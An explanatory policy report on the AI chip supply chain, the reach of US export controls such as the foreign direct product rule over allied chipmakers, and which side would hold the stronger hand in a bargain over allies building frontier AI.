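# US-origin technology, the foreign direct product rule and allied chipmakers: who holds the stronger hand in a bargain over frontier AI

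## The chip supply chain and the bargain in question

Frontier AI is the term for the most capable general AI models at a given time, together with the computing power needed to train them. American companies lead in building these models and in designing the processors that run them. For the most part they do not make the processors. That work falls to firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, the "allied chipmaking states", and those firms depend in turn on American software, machines and parts. (Taiwan is a close US partner without a defence treaty; "ally" includes it for convenience.)

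Each side needs the other, so each can threaten to cut off supplies. The US government has often used its leverage to stop allied firms from selling to rivals, above all China, but has hardly ever used it against an ally's own AI. It is much less clear whether it could do so, and whether the ally could retaliate by withholding its own supplies.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs and sells processors widely used in AI data centres but has no chip factory. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out billions of transistors on a chip and check the design before manufacture. MacroPolo, a research outlet, names two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, as the main suppliers of this software. Many chip designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, often from Arm, a British firm with a Japanese owner.

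The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) also lists Samsung of South Korea.

In the foundry, a chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer, print a circuit pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted material and clean the surface, then repeat much the same cycle many times. Ashley Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* identifies the leading makers of these tools, using industry data from around 2021. Applied Materials, an American firm, leads in most kinds of deposition. In etching, Applied Materials and Lam Research, also American, lead for conducting layers, and Tokyo Electron of Japan leads for insulating ones.

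Lithography, the printing step, gets most of the attention. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that foundries need to mass-produce the most advanced logic chips. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), can make chips somewhat short of the leading edge. ASML leads there too, and its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. Both kinds of machine need wafers that have already been coated with light-sensitive resist, and for advanced work the coating machines come from two Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Screen. Japan also leads in advanced photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern.

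Fabrication produces a logic die, the part that does the computing. The die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips fast enough to keep it busy. The leading maker of HBM is SK Hynix of South Korea. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which tracks who consumes these parts, lists Samsung and the American firm Micron as the other two suppliers. TSMC then mounts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a form of packaging called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the final product before it goes to a data centre.

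### Chokepoints and export licences

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot quickly replace. Japan, for example, dominates wafer-handling equipment, but Lin points out that the technology is relatively simple and that several other countries already make it. A Japanese embargo on this equipment would probably be only a nuisance. American firms dominate chip design software, but it may be a weaker chokepoint because software is much easier to move and use than a lithography machine.

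Chokepoints also shift. According to Epoch AI, the main bottleneck in AI chips was CoWoS packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then moved to memory after TSMC expanded its packaging lines. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines for them. Chokepoints can also weaken over longer periods. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* reports that Chinese toolmakers gained ground in etching, deposition and polishing between 2019 and 2024, though lithography remained a constraint.

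Governments turn a chokepoint into leverage mainly through export licences, which are permissions to send a particular good, program or piece of technical knowledge to a particular destination or customer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also requires licences for certain goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own export controls on lithography machines.

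Licences often come with conditions, as Nvidia's annual report shows for its sales in China. In April 2025 the US government told the company that its H20 chip now needed a licence for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In August the government granted some licences, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue. Nvidia sold about $60 million of chips under those licences. A licence granted in February 2026 allowed small amounts of a different chip, the H200, provided that each chip was first inspected in the United States, where it would incur a 25 percent tariff. When Nvidia wrote its report, it had earned nothing from that licence and did not know whether any of the chips would get into China.

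In January 2025, BIS also published a rule that would have required licences for advanced data-centre chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with most in the second. The rule was perhaps the closest the United States has come to rationing other countries' AI computing power in general. In May 2025, the government announced that it would rescind it.

### The bargain

In the bargain in question, Washington asks an ally not to build frontier AI, or to accept limits on what it builds. In return, the ally gets some mix of access to American models, computing power and security guarantees.

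There is little public sign that Washington has made anyone this offer in full, but parts of it are visible. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. The controls lasted until the end of the month. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. In the same weeks, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. So European governments were promising help with supply while they waited for access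 to models. None of this amounts to a demand that they stop building their own models, and the administration was criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry.

Many allies might give up little by agreeing not to build frontier AI, because they may never have built it anyway. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts the US share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. It judges that mid-sized economies probably cannot reach the frontier alone, which leaves them to choose between "dependency" and "weakness". In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should import frontier AI rather than insist on building it.

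Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, also think Europe cannot compete at the frontier, but they want it to maintain "AI latency", meaning enough talent, data and computing power to build a good-enough model quickly if someone cuts off access to the best ones. The nuclear parallel is Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium and the industry to make them fairly fast. Whether a bargain allows latency therefore matters a great deal. Most allies would give up little if it did, but they would have no fallback if it didn't.

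Negotiators would probably write any limit in units of computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need power-hungry buildings that are hard to hide, governments can restrict the chips, and anyone with access can count the operations. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to pick out models for extra duties. But Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and considers tamper-resistant metering on the chip still a research problem.

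The American half of the bargain is harder to pin down, because it consists of promises about the future. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers what lagging states might ask for in return for letting a leader go ahead. The leader might promise not to develop certain technologies that would undermine a laggard's nuclear deterrent, but by the time other, unforeseen technologies arrive, the laggard may be too far behind to negotiate again. An ally that took this seriously would want its benefits early, or some way to punish a broken promise. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggests trading data centres and supply-chain inputs for "commercial access parity", so that any model on sale in the United States is also on sale in the ally's market. Leicht would have allies sign such deals with the AI companies, not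 with Washington, so that very large American firms have their own reasons to keep access open.

More formal schemes borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members could withhold advanced chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated haven for computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would deny AI chips to states outside it. Both would work well enough against a country with no chip industry. They are less useful for understanding Taiwan or the Netherlands, because any scheme to deny chips needs the help of the states that make them.

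### What each side could withhold

| State | What it could withhold | What would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Design software; deposition and etching machines, with parts and servicing; finished AI processors; access to frontier models; military protection | The ally's chip factories, its AI services and its security |
| Taiwan | Logic dies, CoWoS packaging, server assembly | Output of new American AI processors |
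| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Output of new American AI processors |
| Netherlands | EUV and immersion DUV machines, with parts and servicing | Expansion, and later upkeep, of advanced chip factories |
| Japan | Resist-coating machines, photomasks, some etching machines | Expansion and running of advanced chip factories |

These threats take effect at different speeds. A halt in memory shipments would delay new processors as soon as stocks ran out. A halt in sales of lithography machines would leave installed machines running, at least while spare parts lasted. Customers can lose access to a model the same day, as Anthropic's did in June.

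Some Europeans already want to use chipmaking equipment as leverage for access to American AI models. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* ("Europe must try to enforce reciprocity with the US"), the Dutch commentator Arend Jan Boekestijn (2026) argues that the United States should get no more ASML machines unless Europe gets access to advanced American models, and that if this fails Europe should talk to China. Model users can also turn to China. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the former US official Saif Khan expects much of the world to lean, at least on the margin, towards Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves.

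### Why the nuclear precedent fits badly

The obvious precedent is the American "nuclear umbrella", the promise to defend allies with US nuclear weapons. According to *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Rühle, 2026), more than 30 countries rely on it, and one of its purposes was to relieve allied pressure for arsenals of their own. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) calls such guarantees crucial in dissuading Cold War allies from nuclear programmes. In that bargain, it was mostly the allies who depended on the United States. West Germany and Japan went without nuclear weapons in return for protection, and neither supplied anything the United States needed to build its own warheads. Allied bases mattered to American bombers in the 1950s, but less once long-range missiles arrived. An ally that makes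 AI chips is in a different position, because it supplies the chips it would be agreeing not to use at full scale.

The claim about one-way need is wrong for the 1940s, however. By January 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the American bomb project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide, 68.3 percent of it from the Belgian Congo and 11.1 percent from Canada. In a clause of a 1944 agreement, reproduced in US State Department records, the United States and Britain promised to let Belgium take part "on equitable terms" if they used the ore for commercial energy. By 1951 Belgium also wanted the talks to cover money for its own atomic programme. In their answer, the US State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*, the two governments were sympathetic to Belgian interests but had reservations about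 widening the talks in that way. In a later message in the same records, Belgium pressed for a bigger increase in the price of Congo ore than the two governments were considering, and said that part of the uranium income would pay for its atomic programme at home.

The dependence did not last. Washington paid for exploration and guaranteed purchases, and by the 1958 fiscal year US mines supplied about 39 percent of its uranium and Canada about 36 percent. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the US bought 235,700 tonnes of uranium over the whole buying programme, including 146,000 from domestic producers and 54,200 from Canada. Canada, which also has no nuclear weapons, therefore remained an important supplier for years. The contrast with AI chips holds for most of the allies under the nuclear umbrella from the 1960s on, but less well for Canada. Belgium in the 1940s is the closer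 parallel, because it was a small state with an input that Washington badly needed, and it bargained for a share in the technology until Washington found other mines.

### Where opinion divides

One view is that Washington holds the stronger hand, because allied chip firms cannot operate for long without American software, machines and parts. The opposite view is that the allied chipmaking states hold it, because American AI cannot grow without hardware that the United States is years from making itself. Others think neither side can carry out its threat without wrecking an industry they both depend on.

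The bargain depends largely on whom the firms would obey if Washington and their home governments gave them opposite orders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that in November 2026 the Dutch government called the reach of a proposed US law over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners. That is the government's position, but it doesn't show what ASML would do. People also disagree about which side could replace the other sooner. The uranium case is only mildly encouraging for Washington on this point, because a lithography machine is much harder to copy than a mine.

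Leverage over chips may not carry over to AI. Nearly all the evidence of allied compliance comes from disputes over sales to China, and a government that would give up some exports to please Washington might still refuse to give up its own AI. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American leverage will last only while the gap in capability stays large and allies find the terms of dependence credible.

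## How US law reaches goods made abroad

The United States can claim control over a Dutch lithography machine or a Korean memory stack sent to China, even if it never enters the United States. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules under which BIS issues licences. One part of the EAR, the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), covers certain foreign goods made with American technology and some made in plants with American equipment. Another, the de minimis rule, covers foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value.

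Both rules decide whether an item is "subject to the EAR", which only means that the US government claims jurisdiction over it. Whether anyone needs a licence depends separately on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the current text on the scope of the EAR, uses this distinction throughout. It matters for allies because Washington already claims jurisdiction over many goods that it lets allied firms sell freely, so it could start requiring licences for them without making any new legal claim.

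The law reaches foreign firms through the unpublished know-how, the software and the machines they use. American patents have little to do with this, because information in a published patent is outside the EAR. So are published research and most published software.

### The three tests

The foreign direct product rule is a family of about a dozen rules. Each applies only to a product that meets three tests, which cover what the product is, which American technology or equipment was used to make it or the plant that produced it, and where or to whom it is going.

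The product test usually refers to the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of sensitive items. Advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, for instance, come under entry 3A090. A few versions of the rule have no real product test and cover almost anything.

A product can meet the technology test in two ways. It may be the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, as when engineers use American design software to produce a chip layout. Or it may come from a plant that is itself the direct product of such technology, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is equipment "essential to the 'production' of an item", including testing equipment.

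Under the second route, a single machine can bring a whole factory's output within the technology test. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry has hundreds of machines, nearly all Dutch and Japanese, and one American deposition machine. If every wafer has to pass through that machine, it is essential to production. Because the machine is a direct product of American technology, every chip on every wafer meets the test, even though the chips contain no American parts. A Japanese machine would have the same effect if its maker had produced it with listed American technology. To avoid meeting the test, the foundry would have to replace every essential machine that is a direct product of American technology, including the testers.

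Teter, in *Out of Control*, calls this a "contamination" principle and gives the case of Seagate, a hard disk maker incorporated in Ireland. Seagate legally sent machines to its factories in Singapore and used them to coat disks. The disks were not on the control list, but the machines were the direct product of listed American technology, and Seagate sold the disks to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to which a special version of the FDPR applied. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million. The case is a limited guide to how BIS would treat TSMC or ASML, because Seagate has long run much of its business from California and could hardly avoid being subject to American law.

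### How the rule grew

The US government introduced the FDPR in 1959 to control military products made overseas. According to Teter, the rule remained narrow and caused little controversy for sixty years. It applied to sensitive goods that were made with sensitive technology and headed for particular countries.

That changed in 2020, when BIS rewrote the rule to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips. The licence requirement took its present form that August, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. It works through the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. A footnote beside a company's name makes the FDPR apply, even to products that aren't sensitive. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, notes that the 2020 change was the first time the rule targeted a specific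 business.

BIS added most of the other versions of the rule in 2022 and early 2023. In February 2022 it gathered the scattered provisions into one section of the EAR, § 734.9 (Federal Register, 2022). Within weeks it added versions for Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. In October 2022 it added two more, for advanced computing chips and for supercomputers in China, and in February 2023 it added one for Iran, which had supplied Russia with drones. The two rules of December 2024 deal with chipmaking equipment.

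The versions that matter most to chipmakers now look like this. All of them also require the American technology or equipment described above.

| Version | Product | Where or to whom |
|---|---|---|
| National security (the oldest) | Goods on the control list for national security reasons | Listed countries, including China |
| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4 | Any product | Companies whose listing has the footnote |
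| Advanced computing | Advanced AI chips, HBM and computers containing such chips | Anywhere in the world |
| Supercomputer | Any product | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment | The most important machines, including advanced lithography | China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo |
| Entity List, footnote 5 | Other chipmaking machines and parts | Companies with the footnote, and advanced chip plants in those same places |

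The "anywhere in the world" scope in the advanced computing row is fairly new. BIS aimed that version of the rule at China in 2022, then extended it worldwide in the January 2025 rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the 2025 rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope. An AI chip that TSMC makes for a customer in Amsterdam, Seoul or Taipei is therefore subject to the EAR today, although it doesn't need a licence.

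### The December 2024 equipment rules

In late 2024, Chinese chipmakers were still buying chipmaking machines made outside the United States, which American controls on American machines did not prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced new rules to address this in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It argued that these foreign machines still depended on American technology, if only because they contained chips.

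BIS expanded the technology test to also cover any foreign machine containing a chip from a plant with an essential piece of American-derived equipment. After studying supply chains, BIS concluded that American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume any chip came from such a plant. A single chip in a machine is now an official "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Since all modern chipmaking machines need chips, practically all of them meet the technology test unless the exporter can show otherwise.

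Taken alone, that would have put nearly all of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's China trade under American licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided this by exempting exporters in 33 friendly countries, which it named in December 2024. The list includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS said it exempted these countries because their governments belong to the multilateral export control regimes and have the legal power to control the key machines themselves. A second exemption, for the most important machines, covers exporters whose country has put equivalent controls in place. A Korean toolmaker could qualify for it only if Seoul first adopted what amounts to the American policy.

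The exemption depends on where the exporting business is, so a Dutch company that ships from the Netherlands is covered, while its subsidiary in a country without the exemption may not be. It removes only the need for a licence. The machines remain subject to the EAR, and BIS can take a country off the list by amending a supplement to its own regulations. The statute behind the EAR lets the agency do that without advance notice or public comment. The exemption is a real concession to the Dutch and Japanese governments, but Washington could withdraw it if their controls fell short.

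### Counting American parts

The de minimis rule is simpler and rests on an older idea. It depends on how much controlled American content a product contains, not on how the firm made it. The exporter calculates the market value of that content as a percentage of the whole product's price.

A part counts as controlled only if it would need a licence to go to the same country by itself. Suppose a toolmaker sells an $80 million machine that contains $20 million of American parts. If only $9.6 million of those parts would need a licence for China, the controlled share is 12 percent, not 25. The exporter leaves out parts that would need a licence only because the customer is on the Entity List. American know-how used to design or build the machine doesn't count either, and the FDPR fills that gap.

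There are three thresholds:

- **25 percent** for most of the world, China included. At or below it, the product is outside the EAR on this test.
- **10 percent** for a few countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran.
- **Zero** for certain products, which means that any controlled American content of the specified kind is enough.

The zero threshold now also applies to some chipmaking equipment. One provision applies it to a class of immersion DUV machines when the buyer will use them for advanced logic chips, unless the exporting country has put the machines on its own control list. Japan did that in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, which exempted their exports from the provision. Since December 2024, a zero threshold has also applied to many other machines bound for China that contain an American-made chip on the control list, though exporters in the 33 countries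 are again largely exempt. The proposed law on ASML's China sales would lower the threshold to zero more generally.

### Three cases

**A TSMC chip for a listed Chinese firm.** TSMC needs an American licence to sell even an ordinary phone chip, far from the leading edge, to a company whose Entity List entry has footnote 1. No product test applies, so the type of chip doesn't matter. The chip meets the technology test because TSMC's factory has essential American machines, and it meets the third test because the listed company is a party to the sale. TSMC would also need a licence if it sold an unfinished wafer, or sold to a middleman while having reason to know that the chip would end up in the listed company's phones.

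If the listing had no footnote, the Entity List version of the FDPR would not apply, and an ordinary Taiwanese chip with no American parts could go without a licence. An advanced AI chip would still need one, because the advanced computing version of the rule covers it whoever the customer is. That gives customers a reason to disguise what they are ordering. BIS has responded by requiring foundries such as TSMC to presume, for many advanced logic chips, that the design is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can use one of a few approved methods to show that it isn't. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS narrowed those methods in November 2026.

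Suppose a Chinese chipmaker is buying the $80 million machine above, an immersion DUV machine from the Netherlands with 12 percent controlled American content. The ordinary de minimis rule doesn't bring the machine under US law, because 12 percent is below the 25 percent threshold, though it would be over the limit for Iran. The zero threshold for immersion machines doesn't apply either, because the Dutch government controls these machines itself.

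The FDPR, by contrast, can make an immersion lithography machine subject to the EAR regardless of its share of American content. Which version of the rule applies depends on the machine's precision. The chipmaking equipment version covers the more precise machines if they are going to China. The footnote 5 version covers the others if the buyer has a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List or runs an advanced chip plant. Both kinds of machine contain chips, so BIS presumes that they meet the rule's technology test. But ASML needs no American licence to ship from the Netherlands, because the country is exempt. As long as Washington keeps that exemption, the Dutch licensing office decides whether a machine goes to China.

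The control list covers memory with a bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack that moves 800 gigabytes a second and measures 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3, and BIS says that every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold. SK Hynix's plants in Korea, like other advanced memory plants, use American machines. Because the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule applies worldwide, a Korean HBM stack made with those machines is subject to the EAR wherever it goes.

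SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory needs a US licence only for some customers. The company can send it to TSMC for packaging beside an Nvidia processor without one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it should refuse a licence if the memory is going to a Chinese company in China, and that it should approve one if the memory is going to a plant in China owned by a company from elsewhere. A narrow exception covers less dense stacks going to packaging plants under US or allied ownership. Once the memory is inside a finished processor, the rules for the processor apply instead. South Korea has no exemption like the Dutch one for lithography, so Washington decides directly whether the memory can go to China.

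### People, penalties and affiliates

The EAR also apply to people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they are. A foreign toolmaker could in principle build a machine with no American technology and still need permission for an American engineer to install it. In 2023 BIS exempted many Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, so the restriction now affects firms like ASML less than it did at first. The restriction is also specific to China and to weapons programmes, so BIS would have to write a new rule to keep American engineers out of an ally's AI laboratory.

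BIS can fine violators, as it did Seagate. It can also issue a denial order, a heavier penalty that bars a person or company, American or foreign, from dealing in items subject to the EAR. Finally, it can put a company on the Entity List, which is formally a security measure and not a punishment, but has much the same effect on the company's supplies.

A foundry can pay a fine and keep operating, but either of the other two could close it down. The provision on software keys shows how. Chip design programs and many machines run on licence keys that the customer has to renew, and since December 2024 the EAR have treated a key like the software or machine it unlocks. If BIS lists a company that has already bought software, the vendor needs a BIS licence to send the next key, so the company can lose the use of that software when the old key expires.

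On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company it owned by 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. Stakes held by several listed companies counted together toward the 50 percent. The rule matters to allied states because many such subsidiaries are in Europe and Asia, including Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. The US government suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a truce with China.

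The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and Teter reported that the government intended to let the rule take effect then. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The 50 percent test is therefore in the regulations but not in force, and whether it ever takes effect probably depends on relations with Beijing.

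### Is it lawful?

International law sometimes allows a state to regulate dealings between foreigners, though foreign governments can object that a sale between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one is none of Washington's business. States may make laws for their own territory and for their own nationals abroad. Beyond that, explains Voetelink, who teaches at the Netherlands Defence Academy, a state needs a genuine connection to what it regulates. American technology somewhere in a product's history is a rather weak connection, and Voetelink instead defends the FDPR under the protective principle, which allows a state to regulate what foreigners do abroad when their conduct threatens its security or a few other basic interests. Counterfeiting its currency is a standard example. Voetelink concludes that American security concerns can in principle justify the FDPR, but that Washington should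 do more to substantiate its decisions if it wants other states to accept them.

Teter accepts the principle but argues that the rule now goes beyond it. Controls on advanced chips or missile parts are easy to defend. The Entity List versions are harder to defend because they cover goods that the US government has never called dangerous and anyone else may buy. Trade law raises the same issue. The main world trade agreement lets members restrict trade to protect essential security interests, and panels seldom second-guess them. But in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held that a member must invoke this exception in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security one.

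The Affiliates Rule is Teter's main evidence of bad faith. It would apply to a company that is half British-owned if fifty listed firms shared the other half, even though none of them could control it, but not to a company in which one listed firm held 49 percent and thousands of small shareholders held the rest. Washington suspended the rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, which Teter takes as a sign that security was never its purpose.

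Rare earths go into missiles and fighter aircraft, so China's concession had some security value of its own, which weakens that last inference. Teter also overstates how much the rule covers. The footnote 5 version does have a product test, since it applies only to chipmaking equipment. One of Teter's examples is a French robot vacuum cleaner that a listed Chinese company may not buy because of the chips inside it. That example relies on the "contains a chip" test, which belongs only to the two equipment rules, though the chip could still be a problem if its maker knew who had ordered the vacuum cleaner. The objection about ordinary goods still holds, because footnotes 1 and 4 do cover them.

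The argument in American law is about the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Teter reads this to mean that Congress gave BIS power over items already within US jurisdiction, but no power to extend that jurisdiction. Courts also try to read statutes so that they don't conflict with international law, and the act calls for narrow use of controls that the United States imposes alone. But the act also makes it policy to restrict items that would add significantly to the military potential of "any other country" to the detriment of US security, and courts usually defer to the government on security.

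Teter doubts that anyone will win such a case. No international court could enforce a judgment against the United States, and companies that sue in American courts are unlikely to win. The dispute will probably matter more politically, by giving allied governments a reason to tell their firms not to comply.

### Controlling sales, denying inputs and an ally's own AI

So far this section has treated the FDPR as a control on what a foreign firm sells. Washington can also deny the firm American parts, software and services, which is called input denial. The difference matters most when an ally resists, because control over sales works only if the foreign firm obeys, whereas input denial works through American suppliers, who are already under American law. Input denial also hardly raises the question of jurisdiction, because every state may control exports from its own territory.

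If Washington wanted to stop an ally from training a frontier model, most of the legal groundwork for restricting new chips is already in place. Advanced AI chips are subject to the EAR worldwide, and a sale within one country counts as a "transfer" that BIS can regulate, so BIS could restrict even a Taiwanese laboratory's purchase of Taiwanese chips from TSMC. It would have to add a licence requirement, as it tried to do for most of the world in January 2025. It can also notify a single company that particular foreign-made goods under the FDPR need a licence. If it gives the notice orally, it must follow up in writing within two working days.

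Chips already in the ally's data centres are harder to control, but on paper US law can still reach them. Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use counts as a transfer, and the November 2026 rule on remote access to data centres already relies on that idea. BIS could in theory require a licence before an operator moved its processors from ordinary cloud services to frontier training, although this would not enable it to switch the processors off.

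For a time, US regulations even covered finished AI models. The January 2025 rule added a version of the FDPR for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It applied to certain models trained abroad on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, much as the older versions apply to wafers from a factory with an American machine. It would have controlled the export of those weights, but not their use at home. BIS shelved the rule within months, and in November 2026 it removed the control list entry that the model-weights version depended on. Washington has given up this claim for now, but it has shown that it can write such a rule.

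The security argument would be much weaker for an ally than it is for China. The protective principle concerns conduct directed against a state's security, and a Dutch or Korean company that trains a model for its own market is not obviously doing that. US officials might argue that the weights could leak to an adversary, or that any sufficiently capable model is dangerous. Putting the company on the Entity List would likewise mean declaring it a threat to American security or foreign policy. That would be a remarkable claim to make about a treaty ally's laboratory, though the law's wording may be broad enough to allow it.

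Input denial would avoid most of these difficulties. Washington could refuse licences for Nvidia processors, design software or keys, and an ally without chipmakers of its own would have little recourse. Denial is more complicated against an ally that makes chips. If Seoul ordered SK Hynix to supply a Korean AI project and BIS forbade it, the company would have to break one country's law, since compliance with foreign law is no excuse under the EAR. BIS could punish the company by cutting off parts and service for its American machines. But the same production lines make memory for Nvidia, so American AI companies would soon be short of memory too.

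## The case that Washington holds the stronger hand

Cutting off an allied chipmaker would deprive American AI companies of some of their own supply. People who think Washington would win such a contest mostly accept this, but they expect the ally to suffer more and give way early. Many of them want tighter controls on China. They use "leverage over allies" to mean leverage over those allies' sales to Chinese chipmakers, and they seldom discuss an ally's own AI.

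In Congress, their main project is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, the proposed law on ASML's China sales. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, wants "America and our allies" to "move in lockstep", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to match American controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply the FDPR to their companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control* (2026) argues that the deadline makes the threat a "credible commitment" that would push allies to act.

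The House Select Committee on the CCP investigated sales to China in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which recommends looking for "points of asymmetric leverage" over the Netherlands and Japan in any sector that matters to them. It recommends combining this leverage with inducements such as lower tariffs. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) is more cautious. It recommends using the FDPR against allied toolmakers only as a last resort, and predicts friction with the Dutch and retaliation from China.

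*Challenges to Chokepoints* offers some of the most direct evidence for this view. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the 2022–2024 talks on ASML's sales to China. One American called the FDPR a "pistol on the table". None of the Americans gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. The main reason was the Biden administration's commitment to alliances, though some also worried that allies would design American parts out of their products. Dylan concludes that the United States has "escalation dominance", meaning it would come out ahead however far the two sides raised the pressure.

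These officials were looking back on talks in which they got much of what they wanted. Also, the dispute was about machines for China, and the Dutch had little reason to risk ASML's whole business over those. Retaliation would be harder to dismiss if Washington asked for something the Dutch valued more.

### Design software

*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA in the electronic design automation (EDA) market at over 85 percent. The market research firm TrendForce, which may define the market more broadly, forecast 75 percent for 2025, with Cadence at 32, Synopsys at 30 and Siemens at 13. Siemens EDA has a German parent but is based in the United States.

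Totals like these understate the dependence, because one or two products dominate each step of a chip's design. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate the following shares:

| Step | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, which turns a written description into a circuit | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% |
| Final timing checks | Synopsys PrimeTime | over 90% |
| Physical verification, which checks the layout against the foundry's rules | Siemens Calibre | over 85% |
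| Simulation | Synopsys VCS; Cadence Xcelium | 45–50%; 40–45% |
| Emulation, which tests the design on special hardware | Cadence Palladium; Synopsys ZeBu | 55–60%; 35–40% |

An advanced chip takes 12 to 24 months to design, and if engineers change the tool for one step, they have to redo the steps after it. The foundries depend on these tools most for physical verification. A modern process can have more than 25,000 manufacturing rules, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout to pass Calibre's checks before they will make the chip.

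If Washington withdrew the software, a foundry could still make chips whose designs were finished, but the next generation would suffer. Foundries and software companies start work on a new process about 24 months before production, when they write the design kits that describe to customers what the process can do. ABI Research reports that TSMC expanded its partnerships with all three software suppliers in September 2025 to certify its latest design workflows. Samsung and SK Hynix also use this kind of software to design their own memory, and checking an HBM stack is now almost as hard as checking a logic chip. Both companies could lose access as soon as their licence keys expired.

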